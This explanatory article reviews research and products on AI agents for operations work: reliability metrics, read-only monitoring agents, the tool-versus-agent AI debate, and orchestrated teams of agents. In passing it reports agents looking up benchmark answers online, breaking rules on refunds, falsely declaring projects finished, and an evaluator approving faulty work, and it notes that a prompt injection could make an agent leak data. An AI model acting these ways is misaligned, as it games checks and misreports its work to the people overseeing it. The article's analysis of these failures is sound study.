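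Unlike most ordinary work, METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged all of their work, not just whether it passed an automatic test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

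Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is enormous. He compared the horizons OpenAI and Google published for work inside their own companies with those METR's trend would imply for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Those ratios probably overstate how wrong METR's measurements are. Naam did not have METR results for these models, so he extrapolated them from an index of other benchmarks, and any error in the extrapolation affects the ratio. Ordinary requests may also include some that nobody could fulfil, which would lower an agent's success rate at every task length. But even if the true ratio were only 5, a task that an agent could easily complete according to METR's figures could be far too long for it at work. The shop's repair falls somewhere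 between METR's tasks and ordinary requests. It has a clear test of success (the database runs and the orders are all there), but the agent works on a live system that other people also change.

### Are newer models more reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether reliability improves as models become more capable. They measured 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, using twelve metrics for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

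The study used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The study used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, and was also tested with reworded requests, faulty tools and changed data formats.

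Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA, where a Princeton team found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. The team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and its results include no later models.

Reliability improves much less than accuracy when raw scores are compared, but the difference is smaller when measured by how far agents fall short of a perfect score. On the tracker, the agents with the lowest and highest overall reliability score 0.69 and 0.87, and their accuracies are 17% and 75%. The more reliable agent falls less than half as far short of perfect reliability as the other, and its failure rate is less than a third as high. Consistency, on which the two agents score 0.72 and 0.82, accounts for much of the remaining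 lag. Smaller models often match or beat larger ones on consistency, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task and so vary more from run to run.

The team measures how consistent an agent's outcomes are by scoring each task in a benchmark and averaging the scores. An early version of the paper calculated the task scores incorrectly. It used a variance formula meant for estimating a larger population from a sample, which overstated the spread, and any task with mixed results scored 0. Under the corrected formula, a task with four successes in five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. The team also found that some agents had been looking up GAIA's answers online, and it blocked the sites they used.

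The highest score for consistent outcomes on the tracker is 0.87. With five runs per task, that implies the agent succeeded on some runs and failed on others for roughly 14% to 20% of tasks. The least accurate agent still scores 0.80, mainly because it fails so consistently, so an owner should always read this score alongside the success rate.

Rewording a request can also make an agent fail. For example, it may handle "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan". In tests with reworded instructions, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their normal success rate. Most coped better with faulty tools than with rewording.

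Predictability matters most to anyone who hopes an agent will ask for help when it needs it. Newer models are better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their average success rate. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence can't help the engineer find the 20% it gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also paired successes with failures and counted how often the agent had been more confident about the success. Guessing would score 0.5. The highest score on the tracker is 0.75, but the most accurate agent, which succeeds on 80% of tasks, scores only 0.54. If the shop's agent were like that one, a rule such as "wake the engineer when you are unsure" would be almost as likely to wake her when the agent was right as when it was wrong.

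Safety has improved more clearly, and the newest models break far fewer rules. An AI model judges each task and scores the worst violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. The safety score is 1 minus the product of this severity and the chance of a violation, so it can look reassuring when the behaviour is not. One of the most accurate agents on the tracker scores 0.97 for safety but breaks a rule in about 6% of tasks, with roughly medium severity on average. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

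These results come from only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, and the judge that scores safety can make mistakes. They still support Rabanser and colleagues' recommendation that an agent should meet a higher standard of reliability when nobody reviews its work. An agent that drafts refunds correctly nine times in ten could save a clerk a lot of time. If it issued the refunds itself, the airline would learn about the incorrect ones from its customers or its accounts.

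## What can a read-only agent do, and what does it leave undone?

A read-only agent investigates and leaves the changes to people. Investigation can be a large share of the work. In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), AI agents had to diagnose and repair broken online services, and 60–72% of their tool calls were commands that only read the state of the system. The agents ran about 19 to 28 of these commands before they changed anything.

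### From alert to report

The builders first limit the agent's credentials. At the shop, the owner would give the agent a database login that can run queries but not change or delete records, and a hosting account that can view the servers but not reconfigure them.

Something then has to start the agent. *Working with DevOps Agent*, the manual for an agent from Amazon's cloud business (AWS), lists three triggers: a ticketing system, an automatic message from a monitoring tool, and a person's request. The shop could also run its agent on a schedule, say every ten minutes.

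Next the agent collects evidence. The AWS agent reads metrics (measurements over time, such as free disk space), logs (records of events), traces (the path of a single request through the system), code changes and software release history. Each result affects the next query. If free space began to fall at 1 a.m., the shop's agent would look for whatever started running then.

A read-only agent's last steps are to diagnose the problem and report it to a person. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* gives an example from Azure SRE Agent, a product that looks after services on Microsoft's cloud. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.) An alert arrives at 3:47 a.m. The agent finds that memory use has reached 94% after climbing for two hours, that nobody has released new software recently, and that a restart resolved a similar incident before. It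 recommends a restart and lists this evidence, which is as far as a read-only agent would go.

The evidence may be more useful to the engineer than the recommendation. A restart would reduce memory use but might not fix whatever made it rise, and she can see from the list that the agent hasn't found the cause.

### How read-only are the products?

Microsoft's *Create and use an Azure SRE Agent (preview)* describes three modes that match three of the four designs: read-only, review (human-verified automation) and autonomous. But even in read-only mode, Microsoft sometimes gave the agent a role that allowed changes, because the agent needed it to read certain configuration data.

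A later Microsoft page lists only the review and autonomous modes, although *Execute Mitigations* still mentions a read-only mode. Permissions are a separate setting, so customers can also restrict the agent by choosing the "Reader" permission level.

A Reader-level agent can still make some changes. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, it can close alerts and update monitoring settings. Closing an alert doesn't alter any server, but it could hide a fault from the engineer. The agent can also ask an administrator to let it use their permissions for a single action, and during that action it works as human-verified automation. A buyer who wants an agent that cannot change anything should check the list of roles rather than rely on the name of the mode.

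### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent proposes a response to each incident, and the harness records the proposal without carrying it out. People deal with the incident as usual, ideally without seeing the proposal, and someone later compares their response with the agent's.

Comparing the agent's proposals with the engineer's actions takes judgement. Suppose the shop's agent proposed deleting old sales exports, while the engineer cleared temporary files. The agent's proposal might have been worse, equally good or better. A simple agreement rate would count every difference as an error by the agent, and would count a match as a success even if both chose the wrong folder.

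Microsoft recommends a related trial, in which customers start in review mode and watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks. The engineer sees each proposal before she decides, so it may sway her, which makes her agreement weaker evidence than it would be in shadow mode. But the agent carries out the actions she approves, so she learns whether they work, which she can't learn from shadow mode. Shadow mode also tests the agent's first step much better than its later ones, because those would depend on the result of an action that never happened.

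A trial of a few weeks can miss rare mistakes, just as a short series of practice runs can. If the shop has one incident a day and the agent proposes a harmful command in 5% of incidents, the chance that it proposes none in four weeks is 24%.

### Why most alerts can be false

A fault has to be detected before an agent can diagnose it, and when faults are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose the shop's systems record 10,000 events a day, of which 10 are real faults, and a detector flags 95% of the faults and 1% of the harmless events. On average, it produces 9.5 true alerts a day and about 100 false ones (1% of the other 9,990 events), so only about 9% of its alerts are real.

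In general, if a share π of events are faults, the detector catches a share *d* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless events, then the share of alerts that are real is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

Here π is only 0.001, so the result depends mainly on *f*. A detector that caught every fault would raise the share only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Reducing false alarms helps far more:

| False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
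|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| **0.1%** | 9.5 | 10.0 | 49% |
| **0.01%** | 9.5 | 1.0 | 90% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, an engineer who spends five minutes on each alert needs about nine hours a day to review them all.

A read-only agent can take over much of that job by investigating each alert before a person sees it. Suppose it passes on 90% of the true alerts and dismisses 90% of the false ones. The engineer now gets about 19 alerts a day, 46% of them real, and needs about an hour and a half to check them. But missed faults rise from one to about three every two days. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fault does and whether anything else would catch it. The 90% figures are assumptions, and the agent may find false alerts unusually hard to dismiss because harmless events that trigger the detector probably look like faults.

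### Is diagnosis easier than repair?

A read-only agent would be a natural choice if AI were good at finding faults but bad at fixing them. Two recent benchmarks that compare these abilities produced very different results.

Clark and colleagues built 90 problems on live copies of online services. An agent takes one problem at a time, first submitting a diagnosis and then attempting a repair. An AI judge marks the diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions, and a program checks the repair by examining the system. The judge agreed with a human expert on 95% of 100 sampled diagnoses. The team ran every problem with and without "noise", meaning unrelated disturbances that clear up by themselves, such as a program that crashes and restarts.

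| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Correct diagnosis, with noise | Successful repair | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 63% | 76% | 61% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70% | 59% | 64% | 53% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 51% | 79% | 55% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40% | 38% | 40% | 27% |

The last two columns are also for runs without noise. Stratus is an agent built for this kind of work, and the other two are coding agents.

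Repair was not clearly harder than diagnosis, and Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much better at repair. After a wrong diagnosis, agents still fixed the fault in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and the noise. Sometimes the agent matched a familiar symptom to its usual remedy without finding the cause. In other cases it tried a fix, saw that the fault remained and formed a new hypothesis. A read-only agent can't test a diagnosis this way, so taking away write access may also make an agent worse at diagnosis. A practice copy of the shop's database might be a good place for testing fixes, but that isn't a reason to let an agent experiment on the shop's actual orders.

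When the agents got a diagnosis wrong, they had tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault, even if they had already come across evidence of the real cause. In one problem, the team made a machine's disk return occasional read errors. Claude Code and Stratus blamed the application every time and never suggested examining the disk. The models date from early 2026, and stronger ones have come out since, but an engineer might still want to check the hardware when an agent confidently blames the software.

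Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, made the test continuous. They injected about 60 faults into a live service over an hour, with an average of around six active at a time, and watched for another half hour. Nobody told the agent when a fault began. The harness started the agent every two minutes, giving it the alert history and its own saved notes, and the agent had to work out which alerts belonged together. This was often ambiguous, because between 39% and 76% of alerts, depending on the application, were compatible with more than one active fault.

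The best of the ten methods located 49% of the faults, but no method repaired more than 2.4% of them, mostly because repairs came too slowly. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes before the experimenters removed it, and later repairs earned no credit. In one case, Claude Code identified the faulty service but tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a third fix that the safety rules blocked. It found the right fix two minutes before the fault was due to end, too late for the service to recover. In shorter runs with only five faults, a simple agent handled 17% of the faults from start to finish, but it handled none in the full runs. The short runs differed in other ways too, so the smaller number of faults may not be the only reason. Tian and colleagues also used relatively cheap models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and spent less than $8 per run.

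A rule-based program with no AI came second overall and repaired at least as large a share of faults as any agent. The winner, Keep-agent, combined fixed rules for grouping alerts with a single model call in each round. It cost $0.72 per run with Kimi K2.5, while several agents that made many more calls cost over $4 and did worse. A team that only wants diagnoses may not need an elaborate agent.

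### Arguments for and against

The best argument for a read-only agent is that it can't break what it watches. Tian and colleagues compared the service users received under each agent method with a run in which nobody intervened. With Kimi K2.5, four of the methods made the service between 24% and 51% worse than it was without intervention. The same four improved the service when they used GPT-5.6 Luna, so an owner might not be able to tell beforehand whether her agent will help or do harm. (One method that apparently made no changes came out 7% better than no intervention, so small differences are probably due to chance.) A read-only agent can't do this sort of damage if its credentials really prevent changes, although a badly written query can still slow down a busy database.

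A read-only agent is also simple to audit. If files disappear from the shop's server overnight, the engineer can rule out the agent by checking its permissions. If the agent could act, she would have to go through its log. Microsoft's product records every command with its time, trigger and result, which helps, but somebody still has to read the records and work out which change caused the problem.

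A read-only agent's mistakes also go to a person before they can affect the database. That person may know things that no log contains, such as that the accountants still need last year's exports.

Involving the engineer adds delay. Microsoft describes a typical case in which the investigation takes five minutes and the fix another ten. Microsoft is promoting an agent that does both, so it may have chosen numbers that favor its product, but the example shows a real limit. Even if a read-only agent investigated instantly, the fix would still take ten minutes, plus however long the engineer takes to wake up and find her laptop. The shop would also still need someone on call every night, so it would save very little on staff.

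Missed faults may also become more serious, because an engineer who has a monitor will probably check the disk less often herself, and a fault the monitor overlooks may go unnoticed for longer. She may still delete the wrong folder because the agent wrongly identified it as the problem.

Reading can also do harm by itself, because logs and databases contain customers' addresses and sometimes passwords. Microsoft blocks its agent from running any command on Key Vault, the service where customers store passwords and encryption keys, so that it can't expose them. But in review mode the agent can send emails and post to the chat service Teams without approval, unless the customer adds further controls. An agent that can't change any records could still email the customer list to the wrong person, by mistake or because of a prompt injection, and the shop couldn't undo that leak the way it can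 restore a deleted table from a backup.

### The tool AI debate

The idea of making AI safer by letting it advise but not act is older than today's agents. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed it for artificial general intelligence in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was reviewing the institute, which hoped to make superhuman AI safe by giving it the right goals. He thought that releasing such an AI would probably end in disaster even if experts believed they had got the goals right, and that the institute was ignoring the safer alternative of an AI that only advises.

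The alternative was "tool AI". Karnofsky described an agent as a program that calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data, and then carries out that action. A tool performs the same calculation but shows the result to a person instead of acting on it. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky argued that such a program has no goal of its own and so no reason to trick anyone. He also thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, and expected the same to be true of much more intelligent systems.

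One objection was that a tool has to collect data, which is a way of acting. Karnofsky replied that it could work from the data it has, perhaps with a fixed set of safe ways to get more, and report to people what other data would be useful and why. A read-only monitor largely fits this description. It chooses its own queries, but only from those its credentials allow, and it keeps calculating separate from acting, as Karnofsky's tool does.

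His argument about honesty is harder to apply to a monitoring agent. Programmers wrote the rules Google Maps uses to score routes, whereas a monitoring agent's diagnosis comes from a language model that learned its behaviour in training. The same model might also run an autonomous agent. Removing the monitoring agent's write access limits the damage it can do directly, but gives the engineer no extra reason to trust its report.

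In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that tools would lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons. When a person accounts for half the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can at most double its speed, and as the AI improves, the person takes up a larger share of the total time. The person's contribution may also shrink. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, human judgement won games at first, but by about 2007 players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes. Gwern adds that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, so a tool isn't guaranteed to be safe either.

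Gwern also argues that an AI learns and reasons better if it can act, for example by choosing which data to examine, how long to keep computing and which experiments to run. An agent can also do whatever a tool can by taking no action when action wouldn't help, so it should perform at least as well, as long as it has enough data to learn when not to act.

The economic argument seems to describe the monitoring business accurately. In December 2025 AWS advised customers to limit its DevOps Agent to read-only permissions. In June 2026 it created *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), a set of permissions for operator-approved changes that allows almost every kind of action except those on accounts, identities and access rights. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, dates the agent's first write access to 25 August. Customers still approve the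 changes, so this is a move to human-verified automation, not full autonomy. The economic pressure also varies with the business. A trading firm may lose a fortune in ten minutes, but a shop whose disk fills up once a year won't lose its customers to a rival with a faster repair agent.

The evidence on intelligence is mixed. The agents that recovered from a wrong diagnosis by trying out fixes learned by acting. But the four methods that left users worse off than doing nothing had evidently not learned when not to act, and Gwern's claim that an agent is at least as good as a tool depends on the agent learning this.

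In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues revived the case for AI that doesn't act. They propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts: a model of the world that generates theories to explain data, and a system that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They would train it to explain what people do rather than to imitate or please them, because they think imitation may pass on human habits such as deception. Their proposal goes further than Karnofsky's because it changes how the AI is trained as well as what happens to its output. They also disagree with Gwern about the need for action, arguing that probabilistic predictions are enough to design good experiments, so scientific discovery doesn't require an agent trained by trial and error. This disagreement is still open because their proposal is a research plan.

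Bengio and colleagues expect many companies to build agents anyway and suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the system would block the action if that probability was too high.

Their main worry, losing control of a superintelligent agent, has little to do with a disk monitor, but their emphasis on uncertainty is more relevant. If a report gives a 70% chance of a runaway log file and a 20% chance of a failed backup, the engineer can judge how much more checking to do, but only if the probabilities are meaningful. The Princeton team's results are discouraging on this point, because the most accurate agent was barely more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

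Bengio and colleagues also worry about predictions that change what they predict, such as an election forecast that affects the vote. To avoid this, they would ask the Scientist AI what would happen in an imagined world where the AI had no influence. The shop's monitor has the same problem. If it forecasts that the disk will be full by 3 a.m. and the engineer clears some space, the disk never fills up, and the forecast looks like a false alarm. The monitor should forecast what will happen if nobody does anything, and the engineer should judge it by whether the disk would have filled up without the extra space.

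## When do stateless workers under an orchestrator beat a single agent?

A designer can have an orchestrator divide a job among stateless workers, which remember nothing between tasks. This limits how much each agent has to handle, rather than what it can change. It works best when the parts of the job are independent, or when the whole job is too long for one context window. On most other jobs, a single agent with a strong 2026 model does about as well or better, and it usually costs less.

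### How a job passes through the system

The orchestrator first works out which parts of a task depend on others. In the shop's disk repair, one worker can look for the growing folder while another checks last night's backup, but the deletion has to wait for both.

Each worker then gets a brief, such as "List the folders that have grown by more than a gigabyte since midnight, with the newest file in each. Change nothing." The brief has to be self-contained, because the worker can't see the owner's original request or what the other workers have found. The worker gets only the tools and permissions its part requires. It returns a short result, and the system discards everything else the worker read.

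The orchestrator checks each worker's result by running a test, comparing it with a required format or giving it to a separate reviewing agent. If the result fails, a new worker tries again with a corrected brief. If it passes, the orchestrator merges it with the other results and hands out the next part. Without these checks, errors compound from one step to the next.

### What a fresh start gains and costs

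A stateless worker that misreads a log can't carry the mistake into its next task, although it can still pass the mistake on in the result it returns. Workers are also easier to test than an agent six hours into a session, whose behaviour depends on everything it has read so far. An engineer can give a worker the same brief 20 times and count the successes. If a worker crashes, the orchestrator can start another with the same brief. This is simple when the worker only reads, but if it crashes halfway through a deletion, the brief no longer matches the state of the server.

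Splitting the work can save time, since several workers can run at once, and it reduces how much text the model has to process. At every step, the harness sends the model the whole history so far. If each step adds *k* tokens (words or pieces of words), a session of *n* steps processes

*k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens of input. With 1,000 tokens per step, a 20-step repair comes to 210,000 tokens. Four workers that take five steps each process 15,000 apiece, or 60,000 in total. The real saving is smaller, because each worker needs a brief and may have to read the same files as the others, and because AI companies charge less for text that their servers have recently processed.

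The main drawback is lost context. Suppose the engineer mentions at the start that the accountants still need last year's exports, and the orchestrator leaves this out of the brief for the deletion. The worker has no access to the remark, whereas a single agent would probably still have it in its context window.

The DoorDash engineer Lazzaro (2026), in *Inside One Engineer’s Journey to Master Long-Running Agents*, describes what happens when a brief is ambiguous. Lazzaro used a Claude Code feature called agent teams, in which several agents build parts of a program at the same time. Each agent interpreted the specification in its own way and made its own assumptions about how its part would connect to the others. Every part looked plausible, but they didn't fit together, and Lazzaro threw away work that had taken hours. Telling one agent that it was "the best Go developer who ever lived"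 didn't help either. (Go is a programming language.)

### A program or a model in charge

Lazzaro stopped asking agents to coordinate and instead wrote the orchestrator as ordinary code. The program takes each new feature through a fixed series of stages, including questions for the user, research, design, planning, implementation and review. Each stage produces a document that the next stage starts from.

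Implementation runs in a loop. A worker reads the plan and a progress file, does some of the work, updates the file and reports either success or a need to continue. If it needs to continue, the program starts a new worker with an empty context window and the same file. If it reports success, an agent that has not seen the implementation session reviews the code and either approves it or lists changes for the next worker. Lazzaro considers self-review almost worthless, because an agent that remembers why it made a decision tends to defend it.

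A fixed program won't skip the review, and it can resume at the right stage after a crash, but it can't detect that a stage has become pointless or that the job needs a new one. An orchestrator that is itself an AI model can change the plan as results come in, but it can also lose track of the plan or accept poor work. The shop could use both, with a program that blocks the deletion until the backup check has passed and a model that chooses how to investigate the fault.

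### A test of 260 configurations

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to measure when teams of agents help. The researchers, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared five architectures:

- A single agent does the whole task.
- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
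- In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three agents and checks their work.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate with each other.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents exchange some messages directly.

The centralised team is the closest to stateless workers under an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues ran all five architectures with nine models on four benchmarks and with eight models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. Every architecture had the same tools, prompts and total reasoning budget of about 4,800 tokens per attempt, so the members of a team had to divide the budget that a single agent had to itself.

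| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Relative change | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +80.8% | Centralised, +80.8% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | +0.2% | Decentralised, +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | −1.2% | Decentralised, +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | −3.1% | Hybrid, −2.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | −19.2% | Independent, +1.7% |
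| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | −50.3% | Hybrid, −39.1% |

The structure of the tasks explains the two extremes. In a merger analysis, one agent can read the news, another can read the company's official filings and a third can assess the effects on its operations, and the orchestrator can combine their findings. The Minecraft tasks involve crafting an object. A single agent might look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. The team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory. The look-up was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful.

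Centralised teams took an average of 27.7 turns per task, 285% more than the 7.2 for a single agent. On a fixed budget, the messages between agents leave less room for reasoning about the task. But the budgets may not have been equal. According to the paper's appendix, a single agent could use up to 10 iterations, while the three workers in a centralised team could use up to 45 between them, so some of the gain on financial analysis may come from more searching. The results for fixing software and for command-line tasks are also rough, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

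Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams only 4.4-fold. These figures estimate, from the agents' execution traces, the extra work that coordination failures cause, and are not ratios of failed tasks. Single agents failed about 53% of the tasks, so no team could have failed even twice as often. At the level of whole tasks, Kim and colleagues put the amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates imply that centralised teams failed almost exactly as often as a single agent, and independent agents 1.18 times as often. Having an orchestrator check the work does seem better than joining unchecked answers together, but by much less than a factor of four.

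The paper's best-known rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. This fits most of the table, but not the command-line tasks, where the single agent's success rate was below the threshold and the centralised team still did worse. The statistical evidence for the rule is also weaker than the paper suggests. The threshold comes from an interaction between the single agent's success rate and the number of agents, which is no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.105) when the analysis accounts for all the data coming from six benchmarks.

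The strongest models in the main experiment were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Kim and colleagues also ran the web research benchmark with three somewhat newer models. The best team beat a single agent by 7% with GPT-5.2, which succeeded 45% of the time alone, and by about 40% with two Gemini 3 models, which succeeded about 35% of the time alone. This fits the idea that teams help less when the single agent is good. But the hybrid team wasn't the best for any of the three models, although the paper's formula predicted it would be for all of them.

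### Hundreds of agents on one program

The tasks in that study were short, but orchestration has produced its most impressive results on software projects too big for one agent to finish in a reasonable time.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried in early 2026 to have agents build a web browser from scratch. A single agent lost track of what it was doing and kept announcing that it had finished. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes the company's next attempt, which gave many agents equal status and a shared file in which to claim tasks. Each agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two could claim the same task. Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and 20 of them got about as much done as two or three. Removing the locks made the system more robust, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility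 for the hard problems.

Cursor then separated the roles. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the successive versions. In one, a planner wrote the whole plan in advance, and the system had to wait for its slowest worker and couldn't adapt to new problems. In the next, a single agent planned continuously, handed out tasks, reviewed the code and merged it. Because it had too many jobs, it paused at random, stopped starting workers and declared the project finished too early.

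In the final design, a planner creates tasks but writes no code. It can give an area of the project to a sub-planner that works the same way. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and does not communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner a note describing what it did and any concerns or unexpected findings. The note preserves some of the context that would otherwise be lost because workers are stateless.

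Cursor had also added an integrator, an agent that checked and merged the workers' output, but removed it because one integrator became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. Requiring every change to be error-free also caused delays, because one small mistake could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. Cursor decided to accept a small, steady rate of errors and recommends a clean-up before release.

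With planners and workers, the agents ran for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. These figures show that the agents could keep working together, but they don't measure the quality of the browser, which Cursor never meant for outside use. Cursor also sells coding agents, and it published no controlled comparison with a smaller team. It can tolerate some errors only if developers can undo a bad change to the code, whereas the shop couldn't accept a small, steady rate of wrong deletions.

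A large team of agents can work without an orchestrator. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents used nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 to write a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The agents' compiler can build the Linux operating system. Fanatical Futurist's *16 Claude Code Agents Built a New C Compiler* (2026) reports that no agent directed the others. Each worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by writing a lock file, so locks can work in some setups. Dividing the work was harder. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, when every agent had the task of making Linux start, all 16 hit the same bug and their fixes conflicted. Extra agents helped only after each had its own set of files to work on.

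### Planner, generator and evaluator

An engineer at Anthropic used a much smaller team of three agents to build complete applications. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator writes the program, and an evaluator clicks through it as a user would and reports what doesn't work. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agree on what would count as finished. For one stage of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria.

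The engineer gave the same one-sentence request for this game maker to a single agent and the team, both using Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked fine, but the characters didn't respond to the controls. The team's game was playable, with some flaws, and cost more than 20 times as much. This was one comparison, judged by the person who built the team, and it can't show what a single agent would have done with 20 times the budget.

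In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, concluded that they didn't matter and approved the program. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions repeatedly before it was useful. Even so, Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

Anthropic's successive versions also show that clearing an agent's context and dividing work among agents solve different problems. An earlier system used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish its work too early as its context window filled. Summarising the conversation didn't fix this, so the harness started a new session with an empty window and a written handover. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so the engineer dropped the resets and let each agent run continuously, with automatic summaries. With Opus 4.6, the generator no longer needed to work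 in stages either, and it built a music-production program in one session that ran coherently for over two hours.

Anthropic kept the planner and the evaluator. Without the planner, the generator built a program with fewer features, and the evaluator still caught serious gaps, such as a record button that switched on and off but recorded nothing. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when the model can't do the task reliably alone, and that developers should retest each part of such a system when a new model comes out.

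### The case for one continuous agent

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, argues against teams of agents because every piece of work involves small decisions that nobody writes down, such as how to name things or handle an unusual case. Agents working in parallel make these decisions differently, and their results conflict, whereas a single agent with one history has already seen its earlier choices. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition Does Not Use Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that good collaborators keep track of what their colleagues do and don't know, and that language models did this poorly at the time.

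A better brief only partly answers this objection, because the orchestrator would have to predict which of its unwritten assumptions each worker will need. Kim and colleagues make a similar point when they write of a "coordination tax", where a team has to compress what it knows into messages and loses some of it.

Teams can also look better than they are because they often use more computation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked steps of reasoning. The single agents matched or beat the teams. Teams became competitive when the researchers degraded the single agent's context, which suggests teams help mainly when one agent can no longer make good use of what it has read.

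Cognition has since softened its position. In *Multi-Agents* (2026), Yan, who wrote the original argument, still sees little practical use of systems in which many agents write in parallel. But Cognition now uses several agents on one task, as long as only one of them makes changes at a time. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), the patterns that worked include a separate agent that reviews code and a cheap model that consults a more expensive one on hard problems.

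Cursor and Yan's company wanted different things, which is why Cursor's hundreds of parallel writers seem to contradict Yan. Cursor wanted speed and was willing to clean up conflicts afterwards. Yan's rule fits the shop's repair better. Several workers can safely look for the cause of the fault at once, but two that clear space at the same time might each delete the copy the other is relying on.

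### Do stronger models still need an orchestrator?

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) uses business software tasks to compare a single agent with a pair in which one agent plans and the other carries out the plan. With a weaker model, the pair did slightly better but cost 43% more. With Claude Opus 4.6, the single agent was cheaper and succeeded about as often (78.7%, versus 78.8% for the pair).

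Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, tested seven models that October on 1,514 questions whose answers were spread across files, databases, documents and the web. Each model worked both as a single agent and in a team with a planner, specialist workers and a verifier. The effect of the team depended on how the model behaved alone:

| Models | Behaviour as a single agent | Change in accuracy with the team | Cost with the team |
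|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Check the data before answering | −5.0 points | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | Often answer without looking | +22.8 points | 4.0 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | Look, but often give up | +1.8 points | 2.3 times |

GPT-5.5 answered 54% of the questions without using any tools. A team with a planner that requires evidence and workers that must return it corrected this. Forcing a single GPT-5.5 agent to use a tool before answering, or to make as many calls as the team, closed at most 37% of the gap between the single agent and the team. The single agent typically ran one action and then repeated its earlier answer.

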